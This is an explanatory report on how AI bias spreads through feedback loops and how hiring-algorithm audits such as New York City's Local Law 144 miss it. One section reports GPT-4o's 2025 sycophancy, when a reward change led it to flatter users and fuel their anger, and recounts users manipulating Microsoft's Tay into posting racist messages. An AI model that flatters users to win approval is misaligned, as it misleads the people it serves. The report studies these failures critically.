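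The amount of evidence also made little difference to the models' choices. In another experiment, the models were told either that people in a study had avoided bets with possible losses or that they had readily accepted them. The models shifted their own choices in the same direction, by about the same amount whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. A hiring system with this weakness might give five successful hires as much weight as 500.

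Yechiam and Tarabeih studied choices about money, so their results are only indirect evidence about bias between groups. But hiring records offer many opportunities for the same error. Suppose a company's files show that managers hired mostly men as engineers in a year when nearly all the applicants were men. The hires alone don't show whether managers preferred men or whether men did the job better. A model that inferred a preference for men and copied it would count the earlier shortage of female applicants against the next woman who applied.

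How a question is asked can limit the copying. When GPT-4o considered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reports about other people changed its answers only where the possible gain and loss were equal. Accepting and refusing those bets were worth the same on average, so copying didn't lower the average payoff, just as favouring one group didn't lower it in the hiring game.

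## How do users and model-generated data carry bias back into a system?

People who work with a biased model can pick up its bias, and their later decisions may become training data for the next model. Bias can also return through users' ratings of a model's answers, or through model-generated text and labels that developers collect for training.

### People who learn from a biased model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

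The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a picture gives little clue to what someone will say, the best guess is the more common answer, and always guessing that answer turns a slight majority into a large one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on two other sets of labels, each biased three percentage points toward "more sad". The network's bias was also three points when the labels were otherwise correct, but when they were otherwise random, it answered "more sad" every time.

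Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces with the original biased network. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in 33% of disagreements. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted over time. When working alone, these people had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, they said it 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% of the time in the last 50 trials.

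People had much less influence on each other. A separate group learned from the original 50 people's answers and then said "more sad" about 55% of the time, so they did not significantly amplify the bias. When 50 new people saw this group's answers, they switched in 11% of disagreements, and the share of "more sad" among their own first answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

The network was more biased than the human partners, which could explain the difference. To test this, Glickman and Sharot misled two further groups about whose answers they were seeing. People who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person answered "more sad" 50.5% of the time in the first block of trials and 55.3% in the last. For people who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI, the share rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the network's stronger bias and people's belief that they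 were seeing an AI's answers therefore contributed.

The effect also appeared when people made a social judgement after seeing images from a real product, Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked the image generator for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, and then chose again. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

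Accurate systems can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. The two algorithms influenced people to a similar degree, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. They may therefore not notice when they need to correct for a biased algorithm.

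Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts. People who worked alone lost their slight initial lean toward "more sad" after the first block, so a bias learned from a network might fade too. In the main experiment, the researchers also did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, which would have completed the loop.

### Following a recommendation in hiring

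Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a decision with higher stakes. They had 528 people recruited online choose job applicants with advice from a simulated AI. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were similarly qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Of the four, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic.

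The researchers set the direction and strength of the AI's bias. They based the moderate level on how often three real language models preferred White applicants when ranking résumés. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were:

| AI advice | Share of AI recommendations favouring White applicants | Chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants |
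|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only other applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted a little when the bias was extreme, but they followed a moderate bias almost exactly. Results for low-status jobs were broadly similar.

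The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. Since the other four applicants were similarly good, participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse applicant. The results are therefore strong evidence that human review may fail to remove a bias between similar applicants, but weaker evidence that people would reject a clearly better applicant because of an AI's recommendation. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience did not behave noticeably differently.

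Taking an implicit association test before choosing seemed to help. This is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate racial groups with high or low status. People who took it were up to 13 percentage points more likely to favour applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This evidence is tentative because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work just as well.

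Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Among those who said its advice was unimportant, extreme recommendations that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by 4 points on average, but those that contradicted stereotypes changed them by 49. People may be better at spotting a bias they have heard of.

An employer's files would record all these choices as human decisions. If developers trained the next model on who got interviews, the first model's preference would look like the recruiters' own judgement. The employer would also have no job performance records for the people it passed over. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that biases "compound across generations" through such loops. This is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it by retraining a model on the participants'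 choices.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Users can also change a model's behaviour directly. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline.

Tay's users were trying to corrupt it, but ordinary users can push a model in a harmful direction without meaning to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared too much towards pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

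OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changing the weights in a reward can have this effect. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval counts for 40% of the reward and quality for the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.74. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.775 to 0.75, and training will push the model toward flattery.

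OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But their approval was weak evidence, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

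OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if people keep preferring the behaviour that harms them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it.

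After the update, the model departed systematically from OpenAI's own standard for its behaviour, which discourages sycophancy, so Danks and London could call this a bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum would not, because they reserve the word for unfair discrimination, and OpenAI's account does not suggest that the update treated any group worse than another. A model that flattered everyone equally would pass any test that only compared groups, even if its advice led many people to make bad decisions.

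### How a small skew can grow

Models increasingly learn from text and labels that other models produced. Bias learned this way changes the next model's weights, unlike the bias that a language model can form within one run of hiring decisions.

Suppose that 60% of human-written biographies of engineers are about men. A model trained on them slightly favours the more common pattern, so 62% of the engineer biographies it writes are about men. Developers then train a second model only on the first one's biographies, and the share rises to 64%. A third model, trained the same way on the second one's output, reaches 66%. Each increase is small, but at this rate the tenth model would reach 80%.

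If new human-written biographies make up half of each round's training data, the skew still grows, but by less each time. The second model learns from a mixture that is 61% about men, halfway between 60% and 62%, and produces 63%.

| Model | No new human text | One-fifth human text | Half human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Second | 64% | 63.6% | 63% |
| Fifth | 70% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
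| Tenth | 80% | 68.9% | 64.0% |
| Long run | 100% | 70% | 64% |

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and that no model's bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ. Then, however many rounds there are,

total change in bias ≤ [(m + k) / m] × δ

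The limit follows from a simple balance. If the bias of the training data has stopped growing at some excess e over the human data, then new examples must have the same average excess. The human share contributes no excess, and the model's share contributes e + δ, so

e = [k / (m + k)] × (e + δ)

which gives e = kδ/m. The model adds a further δ, for a total of (m + k)δ/m. With half human text and a δ of two points, the limit is four points, as in the table. With no human text, m is zero and the formula sets no limit.

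The theorem assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset gets larger and that new human data always look like the original human data. The second assumption is harder to accept if people learn from models.

### What happened over successive generations

Taori and Hashimoto tested the result on images. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the model usually labelled pictures correctly. After 90 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When models labelled half of the new pictures, it rose by 0.3 points.

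A harder task gave a very different result. The researchers used photographs of activities such as cooking in which about 70% of the people were women. Their first model labelled 90% of the people as female, so δ was about 20 points. When humans provide half of the new labels, the formula allows an increase of 40 points. That would take the share above 100%, so the formula sets no useful limit here. After 16 rounds, the models labelled 95% of the people as female. For activities in which men were the majority, the share labelled male increased.

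Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tracked accuracy and fairness through chains of models in which each classifier learned from labels assigned by the previous one. With pictures of digits, where colour stood in for social group, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. In one of the two digit datasets, the gaps between groups in selection rates and in error rates each grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When image generators also learned from faces that earlier generators had produced, the minority group eventually disappeared from the data.

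Each new classifier appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when judged by the previous classifier's labels. Wyllie and colleagues saw the decline only when they compared the classifiers with the original data.

In August 2026, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin extended this work to a language model with half a billion parameters in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, then had it write new ones and trained it on those, for five rounds. After each round, they asked it to identify the occupation in real biographies from two options, such as nurse or physician. Their fairness score measures how much more often the model is right about one gender than the other, so a higher score means a bigger gap.

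The model either continued the opening of a human-written biography or wrote a whole new one after seeing three examples.

| | Before synthetic training | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings: gender gap | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Continued openings: general knowledge | 42.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% |
| Wrote from examples: gender gap | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Wrote from examples: general knowledge | 42.1% | 40.6% | 24.6% |

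Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The first-round results support this, especially for the model that continued openings. Existing associations also grew stronger. The model got better at recognising female nurses relative to male ones, and male professors relative to female ones.

Results from the later rounds are less consistent. The model that wrote from examples ended with almost the same gap it started with, but by then its score on the general knowledge test was no better than guessing among four answers. It may have become less biased only because it had lost much of what it knew. The researchers also point out that the model became better at predicting its training text, but they measured this on each round's synthetic text, which may itself have become easier to predict.

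They also tried restarting each round from an earlier copy of the model so that changes did not build up. After five rounds, restarting reduced the gap from 19.4 to 17.9 for continued openings, but raised it from 13.5 to 18.9 for biographies written from examples. Restarting did not reliably reduce the gap, although it preserved more of the model's general knowledge. The model is far smaller than today's leading systems, which may behave differently.

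### Models that prefer model-written text

Developers often use models to filter or grade text, which can affect how much human text ends up in a dataset. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite two studies as reasons for concern. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models rated their own writing above that of other models, even when people judged the quality to be equal. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues found that language models preferred model-written content to human-written content.

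Such a preference could weaken the protection that human data provides. In the example of the engineer biographies, new human text made up half of the training data, and the share about men settled at 64%. If a model now screens the biographies and keeps 60% of the model-written ones but only 40% of the human-written ones, human text falls to 40% of the training data, and the share about men settles at 65%. The effect is small because each model that writes biographies adds only two percentage points to the share. If each added ten, the same filter would raise the long-run share from 80% to 85%.

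The preference may also be unfair in itself. If an employer uses a language model to screen cover letters, applicants who write their own could lose out to equally able applicants who use a chatbot.

### When a loop leaves bias level or reduces it

Feedback does not always amplify bias. Whether it does depends partly on how a model chooses an answer when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the original proportions but is right only 56% of the time.

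Developers who want a stable loop may therefore have to accept less accurate labels. A stable loop would also preserve any unfairness in the original data, such as a shortage of female doctors.

Feedback can also reduce a harmful tendency. Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model complete sentences written by people, some of them toxic. When the model searched for the most likely completion, the toxic share of its output fell from 14.5% to 11.5% over 13 rounds of feedback. The toxic share of the original human text was 23%, so the model's difference from its training data happened to be an improvement. But the same method made the text more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, a rough sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

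A model's output may also tend to return to a certain level of bias. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tracked gender bias in text from a small Google model over three generations, and found that it moved toward a similar level regardless of how biased the starting examples were. Bias would therefore grow if it started below that level and shrink if it started above. Three generations are too few to show that the level would hold for long.

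Developers can also correct the data. In each round, Wyllie and colleagues drew extra examples and selected from them to represent every combination of group and label as equally as possible. This made the classifiers fairer on three of four datasets. It failed on the fourth, a collection of faces, because the image generator produced too few faces from the smaller racial groups. On one digit dataset, the gap in selection rates kept shrinking, but the gap in error rates began to grow after about 15 generations. The researchers measured errors against the original labels, so a prediction that departed from an old imbalance could count as an error.

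In Wyllie and colleagues' experiments, using original data for half of the training examples greatly slowed the decline, but it also weakened the effect of the deliberate correction. Developers can use this protection only if they know which data came from people. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they worried about training on it later.

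A watermark cannot reveal when a model has influenced a person's judgement. Suppose people write half of each round's engineer biographies, but the share about men in their new biographies has moved a quarter of the way from the original 60% toward the current model's share. The share about men then settles at about 65.3%, rather than the 64% it would reach without this influence. If people moved all the way to the model's share, new human text would provide no protection.

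## What do current fairness audits miss?

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats or affects groups differently by a stated measure. An audit can be accurate by that measure and still miss unfair bias, because the result depends on which decisions the auditor counts, for which people and over what period. The best-documented audits come from New York City, where Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms.

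### What New York City requires

Employers in New York City may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. These tools produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. Under *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York, the law applies only if the employer relies on this output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not.

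The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and divides it by the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. A worked example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* includes these figures:

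| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. Under the full rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the summary must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the numbers and rates for each group, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

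No audit result makes a tool illegal under this law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, explains in its *AEDT FAQ* that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also need not cover age or disability. The law sets only minimum requirements (text at intro.nyc), but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every auditor reported only the required categories.

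### The four-fifths rule

Employers usually judge an impact ratio by whether it reaches 0.8. This threshold, the four-fifths rule, comes from 1978 federal guidelines, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes the city's calculations as consistent with them. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

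A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is not a legal finding of discrimination, and the employer can still try to justify the practice in court. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer either. If a company selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. If it selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but chance often produces gaps of that size.

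The rule is also lenient when most people pass. Suppose a tool advances 95% of one group and 80% of another. The ratio of those rates is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, but the second group's members are four times as likely to be turned away.

Federal agencies now seldom act on such evidence. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing disparate-impact rules contradicts Title VII. Rejected applicants can still use a published ratio in a lawsuit, which gives employers a reason not to publish one.

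### Who publishes an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits by 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers had hired graduates of the students' university. Only 18 employers, or 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

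The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If employers hold back their worst results, the average published ratio will be too high even if every audit is correct.

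Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so published audits do reveal disparities. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

In the latest official review, from December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. A Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

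The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a firm that sells these audits. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which now has more money and staff.

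### How pooling hides a gap

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but an audit can follow the rules and still hide a large gap between groups. Suppose the same tool screens applicants for two jobs, and each job has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Second job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
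| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the two groups have equal selection rates when the jobs are pooled. If the first job is in management and the second is in cleaning, a better chance of a cleaning job does little to help members of group Y who wanted to be managers.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 60% of each group's applicants for the first job and 30% for the second. If 80 members of X and 20 of Y apply for the first, and 20 of X and 80 of Y apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 54% for X and 36% for Y. The ratio is again 0.67.

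New York's rules allow auditors to combine data from different jobs and employers. Employers may rely on a pooled audit if they have contributed their own data or have never used the tool before. The rules' worked example uses data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit, and they found audits from different employers with many identical results.

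### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can hide in practice. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants by how they played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

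The records covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, then examined each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions showing adverse impact |
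|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

All the pooled ratios passed, as they had in an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. But 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants showed it. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group. (Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly describes this as a share of applicants.) If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed the screen.

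The researchers arrived at 82 positions after correcting for the number of tests. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some "significant" gaps by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown a significant gap. The share of applications may still partly reflect the method, because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

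pymetrics had tried to remove adverse impact from each model before clients used it, and the games did not ask about race. The study could not establish why gaps remained. The real applicants may have differed from the people in the company's tests, as may also have happened in Amsterdam, where the direction of the bias reversed once the city began using its model.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think they therefore undercounted the affected positions, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They probably did, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race did better or worse than those who did not. The researchers also could not test whether the scores predicted job performance, so they do not know whether an employer could have defended any of the gaps in court. The data come from a single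 vendor, and results for its games may not carry over to other methods such as résumé screening. Many applicants lived outside the United States, although the four-fifths rule is American.

The study also found a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. Of people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, that would have happened to only about 1 person in 6,000. A more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, also showed more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

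An audit of one employer would not show that other employers keep rejecting the same applicant. An impact ratio compares selection rates between groups, so it would miss this problem even in pooled data if every group were affected equally. Some of the applicants who were rejected repeatedly may have been poor candidates for every job they tried. But when researchers had pymetrics score 939 people with 495 of its models, every person got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

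### The rest of the hiring process

A hiring tool is only one step in recruitment. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which sells audits, and the paper recommends continuous monitoring that such firms could help provide.

At the agency, an analyst turns an employer's request into search terms, runs them on a commercial platform called TalentClue and chooses a shortlist from the results. The data contained about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant.

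The shortlists were less equal. For jobs paying €15,000–24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a women-to-men ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 1.01 for lower-paid jobs, 0.83 for higher-paid jobs, and 0.76 for full-time jobs at any salary.

The audit cannot show what caused these gaps. The platform's ranking method is secret, the agency kept no record of search terms, and the data did not include candidates' skills or experience. Gender was also missing from 24% of records. The significance tests treat every pairing as independent evidence, but one person can appear in many pairings, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

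Some groups may be missing from an audit. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but were absent from the data, perhaps because the agency failed to reach them or because someone removed them when preparing the dataset. Either way, an auditor can't calculate a selection rate for a group with no recorded applicants.

The audit's result also depended on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. This would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points even if women's chances relative to men's had not changed. The rest of the narrowing must have another cause, but the data do not show whether it was fairer treatment or a change in who applied.

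It is doubtful that this system would have passed an audit of the kind New York requires in its early years, although Galdón-Clavell writes that it would have passed. New York's rules count everyone a tool selects to move forward, so an auditor would probably have examined shortlisting rather than hiring. If there were about as many men as women, the shortlisting ratio went from roughly 0.7 in 2017, which would have been a warning, to almost 0.9 in 2022, which would not have been.

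### Errors in the audit itself

An impact ratio is an estimate, and missing data about race or sex can make it statistically biased. Suppose a tool selects half of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, so the true ratio is 0.70. All the White applicants state their race, but only 90% of the selected Black applicants and 60% of the rejected ones do, perhaps because some employers ask late in the process. Of 1,000 Black applicants, the auditor can count 315 of the 350 selected and 390 of the 650 rejected. Their selection rate appears to be 45%, which raises the ratio to 0.89, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct the error.

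Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of New York's audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest selection rate that each group might have:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown applicants)

The lowest possible selection rate for a group assumes that everyone of unknown race or sex belongs to that group and that the tool rejected them all. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.90. With 20 more applicants of unknown race, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio could be as low as 0.75.

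By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

One person's score in a small group can also change another group's ratio. In a second worked example in the city's rules, with 168 applicants, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and 12 of 16 Hispanic men scored above the median. The two groups tie for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, the top rate would be 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would fall from 1.00 to 0.75 even though their own results hadn't changed.

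The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This exemption doesn't cover a group of four people in an audit of 168, because they make up 2.4%, but in larger audits it excludes whole groups from the results. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues read, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Dividing by the highest observed rate also exaggerates differences in small samples. Suppose two groups of 20 people have the same true selection rate, 50%. Chance will usually make one group's observed rate lower than the other's, and the audit divides the lower rate by the higher. The result is never above 1, so its average is below 1 even though the true ratio is 1. It falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 500 people in each group, it would fall below 0.8 less than once in 1,000 audits.

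Selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for the people selected, limit what an auditor can learn about mistakes. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 of the 50 in each group do well in the job. The impact ratio is 1.00, and the recommendations are equally reliable. But if 30 of the rejected applicants in the first group would have done well, and only 10 in the second, the tool turned away 43% of the capable people in the first group and 20% in the second. The auditor cannot detect this difference because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

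The required impact ratio leaves out even the outcome data that employers have. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Talogy, which sells hiring tests, argued that an audit should consider whether scores are valid. A tool that chose people by lottery would usually have excellent impact ratios in a large sample but would be useless for finding good employees.

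For tools that give scores, the audit may also test a cut-off that the employer doesn't use. Suppose the audit uses the median score, and 50 of 100 people in each of two groups score above it, so the ratio of the groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them come from the first group, the ratio of interview rates is 6/14, or 0.43.

When employers have too few real records, the rules allow test data. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, and in some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such results have little to do with how the tool treats real people.

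### The case for simple audits

Despite these problems, the basic calculation is worth keeping. An auditor needs to know only how many people in each group applied and how many of them the tool selected. The auditor doesn't have to inspect the model's code or wait years to find out how recruits performed, so the audit can be inexpensive.

A fixed measure also makes audits comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine results from 11 auditors and 22 vendors because the law required all of them to report the same rates. Auditors who could choose their own measure might pick one that made the client look good. Amsterdam's original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three measures and against Dutch applicants by a fourth, so the choice of measure could have reversed the verdict. Auditors still had some room to interpret even New York's simple formula. In 54% of the New York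 audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

Simple requirements are also easier to enforce. An inspector can quickly check whether an audit is on the employer's website, is less than a year old and has the arithmetic right. Galdón-Clavell would let organisations choose their own methods and benchmarks but require them to justify their choices. This could produce audits better suited to each workplace, but a regulator that missed most of the possible violations of a simple rule would struggle to judge hundreds of different justifications.

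Bommasani and colleagues found the gaps at pymetrics by calculating the impact ratio separately for each position. They used the same formula and the same threshold of 0.8, adding only a significance test, so the formula does not explain everything that audits miss.

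## How can an audit account for context and feedback?

An audit can catch bias that appears in use only if it begins before the system makes its first decision and continues for as long as the system runs. For example, a consumer lender might receive 40,000 applications a year, 30,000 from people in the ethnic majority and 10,000 from people in an ethnic minority. A model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and recommends approval if that chance is above a cut-off. Loan officers can overrule the recommendation. Every three months, the lender retrains the model on its latest repayment records.

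### Stating the standard and mapping the decision

The lender should choose its standard before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes it look good. Suppose it decides that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The measure is then the wrongful rejection rate, which is the rejection rate among applicants who would repay. The lender also has to define repayment (for example, in full within 12 months) and decide how large a gap between groups it will tolerate.

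Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen target represents the real goal. The choice of target matters in lending because a model that predicts profit may favour borrowers who pay late and run up fees, while a model trained on the same customers' data to predict repayment would not.

The audit should then list every step at which an applicant can drop out: the advertisement, the online form, the identity check, the score, the officer's review, the interest rate offered and the appeal. Small gaps at these steps multiply. If minority applicants are 5% less likely than majority applicants to get through each of four steps, the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is 0.95 at each step but 0.81 across all four.

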